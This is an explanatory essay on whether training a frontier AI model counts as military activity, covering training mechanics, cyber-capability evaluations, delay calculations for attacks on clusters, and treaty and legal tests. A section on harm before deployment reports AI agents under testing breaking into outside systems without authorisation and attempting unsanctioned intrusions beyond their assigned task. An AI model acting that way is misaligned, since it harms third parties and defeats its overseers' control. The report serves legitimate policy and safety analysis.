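# Whether a Frontier AI Training Run Is Itself a Military Activity

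## What the claim says and what a training run is

Companies make the most capable AI models through training runs, computations that set a model's numerical parameters and often take weeks or months. Each run needs a training cluster, which is a very large number of linked chips with the network and power supply that keep them working together. Commercial firms own the largest clusters. Some of these firms also run defence workloads, meaning computing for armed forces or for intelligence work that supports them, and a single site can run many different jobs at once.

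This mixture creates a problem in wartime. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, sets out the usual starting point. A data centre that an armed force owns or operates is a lawful target, while one that a large cloud company runs for civilian customers has legal protection. Military use of commercial clouds blurs this distinction. An obvious remedy is to keep defence workloads on different sites or hardware from civilian computing, in a way that others can check.

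Suppose a state moves every defence workload out of a commercial cluster, foreign inspectors confirm the move, and the company carries on training its next model there. A rival government may have cared little about the defence workloads and may still fear the model, because of what the state could do with it a year later. Some strategists conclude that the leading cluster is a strategic military asset whatever building or company houses it. Much of the current debate goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that a state on course for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper calls this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

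### What a training run takes in and gives out

An AI model of the current kind is a very long list of numbers, the weights, together with a fixed procedure for combining those numbers with an input to produce an output. Before training, the weights are more or less random. Training adjusts them by trial and error on a huge stock of examples. For a language model the basic exercise is to predict the next fragment of a text. The chips process a batch of examples, and the software measures how far the model's predictions fall from the real continuation, a quantity that engineers call the loss. The software then calculates, for every weight, which small change would reduce the loss, and makes all those changes at once. In symbols:

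θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇L(θ(t))

θ(t) is all the weights after step t, L is the loss, ∇L is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and η sets the size of the step. Developers use more elaborate versions of this rule, but each step still starts from the result of the step before. The chips therefore have to exchange results continually, which is the main reason developers put so many of them close together on fast connections.

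According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In that time, models process billions or trillions of examples that data workers have already collected, cleaned and filtered. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

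Developers periodically save a checkpoint during a training run. It contains a copy of the current weights and the information the software needs to continue, such as its place in the training data. If hardware fails, the run resumes from the last checkpoint and loses only the steps since then. A checkpoint is also a working model, usually weaker than the finished one. Anyone with a copy, the right software and a suitable cluster can continue the run elsewhere.

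Pre-training, the long first stage, produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training then refines. In post-training, developers train the base model further on selected material (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a large collection of radiological images), or they use reinforcement learning, in which software or human judges reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Post-training takes less computing than pre-training but much more human labour. Since the start of 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. "Training run" can therefore mean one very large computation or a series of computations, and the later ones do not have to run on the same machines as the first.

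A training run produces a set of files containing the model's weights. The files are large, but a developer can copy them to another data centre and use them without the cluster that made them. Running the finished model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. A defence ministry that uses a model for planning or for finding software flaws is doing inference, and with a copy of the weights it can do so on its own hardware. According to *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, inference benefits from being near its users, because they notice delay, while training runs depend far less on location.

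A model's capabilities can also be passed on without anyone copying its weights. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation is cheap, but because it needs a stronger teacher, it cannot by itself produce a model better than any that exists.

### What makes a run "frontier"

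A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest any model has reached at the time. A training run that counts as frontier today may therefore not count as frontier two years later. Calling a model "frontier" during its training run is also partly a forecast, because the developer finds out how capable the model is by testing it.

People outside the company usually judge by size. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, as the largest site Epoch AI tracks, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing hardware as of November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

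Epoch estimates these figures from satellite images, building permits, company announcements and the cooling equipment visible on the roof. It believes about four in five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures also describe the capacity of the site rather than the size of any training run there. A data centre may draw less power than its full capacity, and its operator may divide it among many users and jobs. A rival with good satellites can therefore learn that a site is big enough to train a frontier model without knowing whether such a run is under way.

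### The claim in four premises

The argument that a leading training cluster is a military asset in its own right has four parts:

1. A frontier model may bring a large military advantage to the state that controls it.
2. The training cluster is the bottleneck in making the model, so disabling the cluster would prevent the model or delay it for a long time.
3. The developer's civilian intent does not remove the danger.
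4. The site therefore remains a target after the state has moved its defence workloads elsewhere.

Writers differ on how large the military advantage would have to be. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it could overturn the nuclear balance as well. The stronger idea is often called decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to dominate the others, including those with nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add the condition that the leading state could hold that position indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but they treat the fear of it as a separate matter, because a government acts on what it believes about a rival's model. The word "may" in the premise can therefore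 refer either to what the model could do or to what a rival thinks it could do.

The bottleneck premise is that a model's owner could replace its data, skilled staff and methods in time more easily than its cluster. Brookings makes a related point about how much value is concentrated in a single facility and how quickly losing one could become a strategic disadvantage. For any given model, the premise holds only until the developer has copied the finished weights to other sites. After that, destroying the cluster no longer deprives the developer of that model, though it may delay the next one.

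Even if a company trains a model only to sell office software, a rival could still see the model as a capability of the company's home state. Patell and Guest describe three ways this could happen, none of which depends on the company's intent. The government might buy the model, the government and the company might become more closely entangled over the years, or the rival might wrongly believe that the two are close.

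The last item in the list is a conclusion from the other three, and it goes further than the usual worry about separating civilian from military AI, which is that states will cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could enforce rules on their own use, warns that even if states could verify one another's known military facilities, some would still suspect that nominally civilian computing was serving military ends. Inspection can reduce that suspicion, and it is easier away from armed forces, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres off sensitive military sites, where visiting inspectors might pick up secrets. The four-part claim would stand even if the inspectors found nothing, because the rival fears the declared, civilian run itself.

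*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for separate civilian and military staff, funding and models as well as infrastructure. Requiring separate models would go much further than requiring separate sites, because a state can move defence work out of a commercial cluster and later run a model trained there on a military cluster.

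### Three questions inside the word "military"

People who call a training run "military" may mean that the activity itself is military, that a state may lawfully attack it, or that a rival has reason to attack it. These claims concern classification, law and strategy respectively, and they require different kinds of evidence.

Whether a training run is a military activity might depend on who carries it out, who pays for it, what they intend to do with the model, or what the model can do. These tests can give different results for the same run. If a commercial developer with a small defence contract trains a very capable model, the run would count as civilian under some of them and military under others.

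Whether an attack is lawful depends first on whether there is a war. In an armed conflict, a state may direct attacks only at military objectives, as defined in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. These are objects that "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military ...", as quoted in Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Destroying, capturing or neutralising the object must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither condition refers to who owns the object. In peacetime, a different body of law governs whether a state may use force against another at all.

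Whether a rival has reason to attack depends on what its leaders believe about the model, what they expect an attack to achieve, what retaliation they fear and what else they could do. Burdette and Demelash take this approach in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which describes variables that raise or lower the risk that a state will go to war over advanced AI.

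Bombing a cluster to stop an unfinished model is normally a preventive attack, since the model cannot yet do what the attacker fears. A preventive attack uses force to stop a threat that may arise later, while a pre-emptive attack answers one that is about to occur. Until 2010 the US Department of Defense's military dictionary defined a preventive war as one that a state begins in the belief that conflict is inevitable though not imminent, and that waiting would be riskier. Its entry for a pre-emptive attack, dropped in 2011, required incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack was imminent. The dictionary's definition of preventive war is narrower than the general idea, since a government might attack a cluster without thinking war inevitable, because it could not accept the risk of what the model might become.

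Familiar cases show that the answers can differ. An army field hospital is part of the armed forces, but the Geneva Conventions protect it from attack unless someone uses it to harm the enemy. A road bridge that civilians built for their own traffic can become a lawful target when an army starts moving supplies across it. A besieging general may have strong reasons to burn the crops that feed a city, but Additional Protocol I forbids it. A general may also be legally free to shell a distant barracks but decide that it is not worth the ammunition.

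In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Iran evidently saw a reason to strike them, but according to Just Security, a journal of law and security, public reporting does not show whether any of the warring armed forces had used them.

The answers can also change independently of each other for a training run. If a rival country's intelligence service decides that a company's next model will leave that country defenceless, the country gains a reason to attack, even though the company has done nothing new and the law has not changed. If a defence ministry pays for the whole run, the work becomes military by most tests, but a rival that expects a mediocre model may still see no reason to go to war over it.

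## How a training run becomes military capability

A set of weights has no military effect until someone turns it into a tool and uses it. A model that a company trains for general customers usually reaches military use in five steps: general training, later training in skills such as coding and cyber work, adaptation to military data, installation on classified networks, and use in operations. Different people control these steps, and some take far longer than others. The training cluster is used mostly at the start, so the military value of attacking it depends on how much the later steps contribute and whether they can continue without the cluster.

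### General training

The first stage of training takes weeks or months and requires chips, power, engineers and a great deal of text and code. The developer's managers decide to start it, usually with paying customers such as programmers and office workers in mind, and nothing in the procedure is specific to armed forces.

A model may gain some military usefulness from material that its developers gathered for civilian purposes. A model that predicts the next line of a program well has learned a good deal about how programs work and fail, and an intruder can use it to find faults just as a repairer can. Personal data can have a similar effect. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that the training data of commercial models often includes information about civilians, which developers scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. Intelligence services can use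 the same information for surveillance and choosing targets.

### Later training for coding and cyber work

In post-training, developers can reward the model for writing programs that pass tests. The company again makes this choice, mainly for commercial reasons, because customers pay for models that write software and look for weaknesses in it. Each round of training may take weeks, and developers often run several.

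The best-documented case of a commercial model with serious cyber skill is GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that recent tests had found large advances in coding and cybersecurity. The company could no longer rule out that the model had reached Critical, the top level on its internal scale of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the company's first model at that level.

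Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attack code for them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI qualifies its finding about Astra, saying the model can do such things "with the right tools and access".

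OpenAI first tested Astra on a benchmark of writing attack code for known software flaws, where it scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text. It also used two flaws that were not yet public, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. In separate work with human experts, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

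OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, using the wider access it gives to approved security specialists. The default public version refuses much of this work. An outside firm, Irregular, also tested the model, though together with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of this proves that cyber skill appears by itself once a model is large enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* does not separate the effect of general training from that of later training on security tasks. OpenAI also sells the skill to people who defend networks, which gave it sufficient commercial reason to develop the skill on purpose. This gives some support to the premise that a company's civilian intent does not remove the danger, because the market for defending networks rewards an ability that attackers also want.

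### The UK cyber range tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, provides independent evidence by testing models from several companies. Some of its tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model tries to carry out a whole attack instead of solving a single puzzle.

Models' scores on AISI's tests rose quickly over 2026. In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic. The model succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level security tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a range named "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

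AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model, which AISI received later, finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and another range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A model's cyber ability can therefore change noticeably between two saved copies, without a product launch that a rival could observe.

The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with help from the US security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no route planted for the model to find. The model started on a machine connected to the network, without login details, and had to take administrative control of the research section. AISI's *GPT-6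 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

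### What still separates a test result from an attack

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these tests. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the simulated company, unusually, had no cloud services or real employees. A set-up fault also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

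Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as writing that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, because many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

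To use the model in an attack, an attacker needs a version without refusals, a way into the target network and a means of avoiding detection. The attacker also needs software that lets the model operate ordinary hacking tools, read the results and try again, which the NCSC calls an agentic offensive framework. Criminals and other attackers already use such frameworks, and the NCSC has recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to the agency's guidance, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, these attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, but they exploited old weaknesses and gave the attackers no ability that ordinary hackers lacked.

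A military cyber unit probably has most of these additions already, including specialists, hacking tools and long-standing access to some foreign networks. Such a unit may need little work to turn a finished model into a usable tool. It may not need to adapt the model to military data at all, since the software it attacks is often the same software that companies use. The evidence shows that commercial training has produced a skill that armed forces want, but this supports only part of the premise that a frontier model may bring a large military advantage. AISI's range simulates a research company's network, so its results are weak evidence of how a model would perform against an air-defence network whose operators expect an attack.

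How long the advantage would last is also uncertain. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an AISI comparison in which open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models in cyber skill by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The NCSC therefore expects open models with skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. AISI cautions that the comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps in closed ones. If the gap stays this small, a state that wanted to benefit from a cyber lead would have to use it within months, while defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws.

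### Adaptation to military data

A general model lacks the data for other military work, because public text contains little about how a particular submarine sounds or what an enemy brigade looks like on radar. An armed force has to supply its own recordings, images and reports, and specialists then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on this narrower collection. The armed force decides whether to release the data, and it also needs the company's cooperation unless it uses a model with openly available weights.

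An armed force can fine-tune a model on its own hardware. Gathering, clearing and labelling the data often takes longer than the fine-tuning, and armed forces publish little about how long this work takes.

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that AI systems use familiar kinds of software and chips, and that only what they learn from their data is unique to them. They also argue that the neural networks underlying current models cannot solve tasks outside the range of their training data, and that smaller models built for one military purpose do that job better. They dispute that more computing reliably yields more capability, noting that researchers have made equally capable copies of large models with much less computing. If they are right, the largest training cluster matters much less to military power than people who fear it assume, and a rival should worry more about archives of sensor data.

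Given the cyber results, the argument from data is weak for software, but it remains persuasive for sensors and targeting. A general commercial model broke into a network whose designers had not deliberately left a way in, which is hard to explain if models are strictly limited to familiar tasks. Cyber work is a favourable case, however, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check at once whether an attack worked. Examples of camouflaged missile launchers are scarce and secret, and a mistake in recognising one may come to light only after a strike.

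### Classified networks and use in operations

Armed forces keep their most sensitive data on networks with no connection to the public internet. To run a model there, technicians have to install a copy of the weights on computers inside the network, or on a special section of a commercial cloud, and connect it to the databases and screens that staff already use. Security officials must accept the risks before the model can operate. In the United States, this requires authorisation from a designated official, which can take months. Later versions of a model should take less time once the connections exist.

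The developer also has a say at this point. OpenAI reports that the public version of Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in a test designed to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A military customer that wanted offensive help would therefore need a different version, which the developer would have to agree to provide. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in February 2026 showed that other uses can also require the developer's agreement. A state that had stolen the weights could run them without that agreement or the commercial service's monitoring, and could train out the refusals.

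In operations, commanders decide whether and how to use the model, and its effect depends on much besides the weights. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that evaluating how well AI supports targeting requires examining the model together with its data, interfaces and operators, the command structure and the pace of the work. A model that does well on a fixed benchmark may perform quite differently when staff have to judge thousands of its suggestions in seconds each. Companies' own tests cover little of this because military decision support is not among the areas companies use to determine whether a model is safe to sell.

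US forces used machine vision in targeting from 2021 and language models later, including in the 2026 war with Iran. Adoption has outpaced testing, so outsiders have little basis for judging how much the models contribute. The Department of Defense, for example, reported that adding a layer of civilian data to one of its targeting platforms and using an AI assistant together cut the time needed to check information about civilians by 97% in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified the figure, and that faster checks are not necessarily more accurate.

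General training translates into battlefield effects much less directly in targeting than in cyber operations. In targeting, the model is one component among many, and a rival with a slightly weaker model but better sensors and better-trained staff might well do better overall. In cyber operations the model can do more of the work itself, so it is easier to imagine a single training run producing a large, sudden advantage, although nobody has demonstrated one.

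### Harm before anyone deploys the model

In all of the steps so far, somebody decides to use the model. In 2026, however, AI agents that developers were testing or training reached external computer systems without authorisation. An agent here is a model that can take actions on a computer by itself. OpenAI reports that agents running one of its cyber evaluations compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. AISI has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its routine cyber tests.

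OpenAI now treats unauthorised actions by a model as a risk during development as well as after release. After the Hugging Face incident it paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

The evidence on whether newer models behave better is mixed. OpenAI gave models a chance to break into systems outside their assigned task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Four weeks later, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's own simulations. Both results may be correct because the tests differed, but good behaviour in one setting evidently does not guarantee it in another.

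These incidents suggest that a training run can cause harm before anyone deploys the model. The affected system might be in another country, and its government might not be able to tell an accident from a deliberate intrusion. Unlike the danger most strategists discuss, this one does not depend on the model giving its owner an advantage. Better isolation of training and test systems would reduce it but would not ease a rival's fear of the finished model.

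### When the cluster matters

The training cluster matters less once the developer has copied the finished weights elsewhere, and the Zero Energy results suggest that some military uses would then need little computing. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical price of $168 per run, a thousand runs like those in Zero Energy would cost about $168,000, a trivial sum for a government. An intelligence service that had the weights could probably do this work without the training cluster.

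Some military uses require running very many copies of a model at once. A state that wanted AI agents to do large-scale weapons research, or to analyse all of its intercepted communications, would need a great deal of hardware for inference. The training cluster could supply it after the run ended, because the same chips can do both training and inference. The cluster might then remain militarily important after training, or become more so.

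It is uncertain how companies divide their computing between these tasks. Brookings judges that inference and research appear to take a growing share, but sets out conflicting estimates. The International Energy Agency stated in 2026 that AI's energy use had already shifted decisively from training to inference. The consulting firm McKinsey projected in December 2025 that inference would demand more energy than training from 2027. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI had concluded a few months earlier that the trend was unclear, since more demand for AI might lead companies to invest in training larger models. If inference comes to dominate, military capability would be spread over more sites, and an attacker who destroyed the largest one would remove a smaller part of it.

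A developer that has lost a cluster can also switch chips from research or serving customers to the interrupted run. The run may then be slower, because a site designed to answer customers' questions may lack the fast connections that training needs. Brookings also describes training clusters as costly and slow to rebuild, which supports the bottleneck premise for a developer with no other suitable site.

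Brookings lists model weights among the assets that foreign intelligence services might steal from a data centre. A state that obtained them could adapt and deploy the model without training one itself.

### How long an attack would delay a run

How long an attack delays a training run depends heavily on the developer's preparations. Suppose a run should take 90 days, an attack destroys the cluster on day 60, and the developer can immediately switch to a replacement cluster that works at half the speed. If the developer has an up-to-date checkpoint at another site, the remaining 30 days of work take 60 days, and the run ends on day 120, 30 days late. Without a checkpoint, the developer has to redo all 90 days of work, which takes 180 days, and the run ends on day 240, 150 days late.

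The same calculation in symbols is:

D = h + w + (T − c)/s − T

D is the delay, T is the planned length of the run, and h is the day of the attack. w is the wait for a replacement cluster, and s is that cluster's speed as a fraction of the original's. c is the day of the last surviving checkpoint, or 0 if none survives. The table shows how the delay changes for an attack on day 60 of a 90-day run.

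| Surviving checkpoint | Speed of replacement | Wait for replacement | Run ends on day | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | Full | None | 90 | None |
| Up to date | Half | None | 120 | 30 days |
| One week old | Half | None | 134 | 44 days |
| Up to date | Half | 60 days | 180 | 90 days |
| None | Full | None | 150 | 60 days |
| None | Half | None | 240 | 150 days |
| None | Half | 60 days | 300 | 210 days |

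An off-site checkpoint saves 120 days in the basic example and costs very little compared with the cluster. The cluster is therefore a serious bottleneck mainly for a developer that keeps every checkpoint on one site or has no second cluster. A half-speed replacement is a reasonable assumption for the largest companies. According to Epoch AI's figures, the capacity of the largest clusters has been doubling in less than a year, so a cluster with half the capacity of today's largest would have been the largest less than a year ago. The company would still have to own or rent such a cluster and divert it from other work.

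Checkpoints change the best moment to attack. If the developer has current checkpoints stored elsewhere and a half-speed replacement, an attack on day 10 delays a 90-day run by 80 days, and an attack on day 80 delays it by only 10. Without those checkpoints, the delays are 100 and 170 days, so the attacker gains more by waiting. An outside government would struggle to find out whether such checkpoints exist, because satellites cannot see files being copied to another building.

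Open models trailed closed ones in cyber skill by four to seven months. A developer with a lead of that size would keep most of it after a 30-day delay, but a 150-day delay could eliminate it. A government racing a close competitor that has its own closed model might lose its lead after a far shorter delay.

The formula leaves some things out. The developer could stop pre-training at the day-60 checkpoint and go straight to post-training, accepting a weaker model sooner. An attack might also kill engineers or frighten investors, which could delay work more than losing the chips would. Later models would be slowed as well, because every run of the same size would take 180 days instead of 90 on the half-speed replacement until the company had rebuilt. Over a year or two, these delays could harm the company's programme more than the attack harmed the run it was meant to stop.

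## How states and treaties decide what counts as military

International law has no single definition of "military activity". Diplomats and legislators have written separate rules to decide, for example, which disputes a court may hear, which new weapons government lawyers must examine, and which products a safety regulator may inspect. These rules mainly sort activities by who carries them out, who pays for them, what they consist of, and what they could lead to.

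### Four tests for one training run

Suppose a company trains a general model with money from investors and customers, and earns a small part of its income from a contract to supply models to its own country's defence ministry.

Under an actor test, this run is civilian because a company's engineers carry it out. The test is easy to apply because it is usually clear who employs whom. But a government can get around it by hiring a contractor, and the test also counts an army's payroll office as military.

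A funding test gives nearly the same result, because the ministry pays to use finished models while investors pay for the training. But the company can spend the ministry's money on its next run, and a ministry that promised in advance to buy most of a run's output would in effect have financed that run.

An activity test is harder to apply. During general training, the chips do the same arithmetic whether the future customer is a bank or an air force. Later stages are sometimes clearer. Fine-tuning on classified radar images is military work by any ordinary standard, but rewarding a model for finding software flaws could count as civilian or military.

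Under a consequence test, the run could count as military even if the company had no defence contract, because a government might later use the model for military purposes. The claim that a leading cluster is a military asset whatever its owner intends depends on this test. The test could also cover steelworks and physics departments, which can contribute to weapons too, so rule-makers need a threshold. Nuclear inspectors, for instance, monitor civilian uranium enrichment because of what it could produce.

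| Test | Result for the example run | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Civilian | Ministry staff take charge of the run |
| Funding | Mostly civilian | The ministry pays for the training itself |
| Activity | Unclear during general training | The developer trains on military data or tasks |
| Consequence | Military, if the model is capable enough | Testing shows that the model is weak |

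### Warships and the law of the sea

The most fully developed judicial test of what counts as military comes from a dispute about ships. Members of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea can normally take each other to a court or arbitral tribunal over the convention's terms. Article 298 lets members opt out for some kinds of dispute, including those concerning "military activities", but the convention does not define the phrase.

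On 25 November 2018 Russian vessels fired on and seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, which connects the Black Sea to the Sea of Azov, and arrested the 24 servicemen on board. Ukraine brought a case, but both states had opted out of adjudication of disputes about military activities, so it could go ahead only if the incident was not a military activity. Russia, which was prosecuting the sailors for crossing its border illegally, argued that the incident was military. Ukraine argued that Russia had been enforcing its own law, although the seized vessels were naval.

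The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) ruled first, on Ukraine's request for urgent measures, in *Three Ukrainian Naval Vessels* (2019). The judges held that the decision should rest mainly on "an objective evaluation of the nature of the activities in question". The type of ship and the parties' own labels might be relevant, but neither could settle the matter alone. The judges found that the dispute was about the rules of passage through the strait, which is not a military subject. They also noted that the Ukrainian vessels had given up on the passage and turned for home when Russia chased them, fired warning shots and then fired at them. They thought this looked like an arrest at sea, and concluded provisionally that the military exception did not apply.

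In 2022 the arbitral tribunal hearing the main case, with the Permanent Court of Arbitration as its registry, adopted the same test but reached a different result for part of the incident. The arbitrators gave weight to the Ukrainian vessels' orders to sail covertly, their constant contact with the defence ministry and the security-service personnel on board. During a stand-off of about eight hours, one Ukrainian vessel had raised its guns, and Russia had brought in a ship from its Black Sea Fleet and military helicopters. The arbitrators thought the matter might well have counted as law enforcement if commercial ships had disobeyed the same Russian orders. They therefore treated the identity of the actors as evidence of what kind of activity it was.

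The arbitrators also rejected Ukraine's argument that an activity must be either military or law enforcement from start to finish. They classed the stand-off as military and the later detention and prosecution of the crews as non-military. They postponed a decision on the chase and arrest. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's case page, *Dispute Concerning the Detention of Ukrainian Naval Vessels and Servicemen*.

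Article 298 determines only whether a tribunal may hear a dispute, and no court has applied it to computing. By analogy, though, the case suggests that a training run would not be classed as civilian just because a company runs it. Orders from a defence ministry, secrecy instructions and officers on site would all be relevant. If a company finished general training as a commercial project and then began post-training under a ministry's direction, a tribunal could classify the two stages differently. The comparison is weakest on proof, because the judges had agreed facts about who sailed where and who fired, while outsiders can see little of a training run.

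### Weapons reviews

Additional Protocol I, which defines military objectives, also contains a duty that applies in peacetime. Under Article 36, a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether its use would break international law. The Protocol binds China but not the United States, which has never ratified it.

The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means of warfare" or "method of warfare". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes a weapon as an instrument that can be used to carry out attacks, and treats things that cause physical harm in their normal or expected use as weapons. Some states, including France, Germany and Japan, also count a cyber operation as an attack if it stops a computer system from working. A means of warfare is equipment that is not a weapon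 but directly affects a force's offensive capability. A method is the general way in which a force uses weapons or equipment, such as bombing from high altitude.

On these definitions, a general model fresh from training is probably none of the three. It is normally used to write text and code, and it does not directly affect anyone's offensive capability until somebody connects it to a military task. If a cyber unit builds the model into software that attacks networks, that software could count as a weapon. Buchan argues that systems which help staff choose targets are means of warfare, even when humans make the final decision. His examples are Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used in Gaza to identify people and buildings as possible targets. He excludes systems that only map terrain or help ships and aircraft navigate. The same model weights could therefore require review in one military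 office but not in another.

A significant change can also make an existing system count as new. Buchan gives the example of a state modifying defensive software to pursue intruders into their own networks. By the same reasoning, further training that gave an already adopted model a strong offensive skill could trigger another review, though routine improvements would not.

American practice is narrower, because the Department of Defense reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy but does not generally review other means of warfare. The United States also denies that Article 36 binds states outside the Protocol. Many states that have accepted the duty probably do not carry it out, since fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews.

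Article 36 applies to states, and a company that trains a model has no duty to review it. Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that companies need not make their products comply with the law of armed conflict, so a ministry may find out late that it cannot lawfully use what it has bought. They argue that the applicable rules depend on what a system does. A program that schedules vehicle maintenance will probably raise no issue under the law of armed conflict, while one that nominates targets almost certainly will.

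The training run may still matter to a review. Buchan expects reviewers to understand how developers trained and tested a system, and they may need the company's help to do so. UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239, which 159 states supported in December 2024, affirmed that international law applies to all stages of the life cycle of AI "in the military domain". That wording would cover training a military system, but it does not settle when a general model enters the military domain.

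### The European exclusion

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies regardless of the type of entity carrying out the activity, so a private contractor can qualify and a defence ministry does not qualify automatically. According to its preamble, the Act still covers systems sold for both military and civilian purposes, as well as military systems later used for civilian work.

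A commercial frontier model that both office workers and an army use therefore remains subject to the Act, while a version that only the army uses may fall outside it. The exclusion also refers to AI systems, meaning working products, and the Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. European regulators can thus learn of a large training run before it ends because of what the model might be able to do, while still treating the model as a civilian product.

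However, the exclusion is weak evidence about whether training is military. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to member states, and the drafters were marking that limit on the Union's powers rather than deciding which technologies are military.

### What American agencies have done

American agencies have not settled on one classification for frontier training. In mid-2025 the Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The agreements covered prototypes of AI tools for defence work, so they are little help in applying a funding test, which depends on who paid for the companies' training runs.

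In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum that aims to give military users the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. If the department achieves this, the armed forces could be using a model that a company trained for ordinary customers about a month after the model's release.

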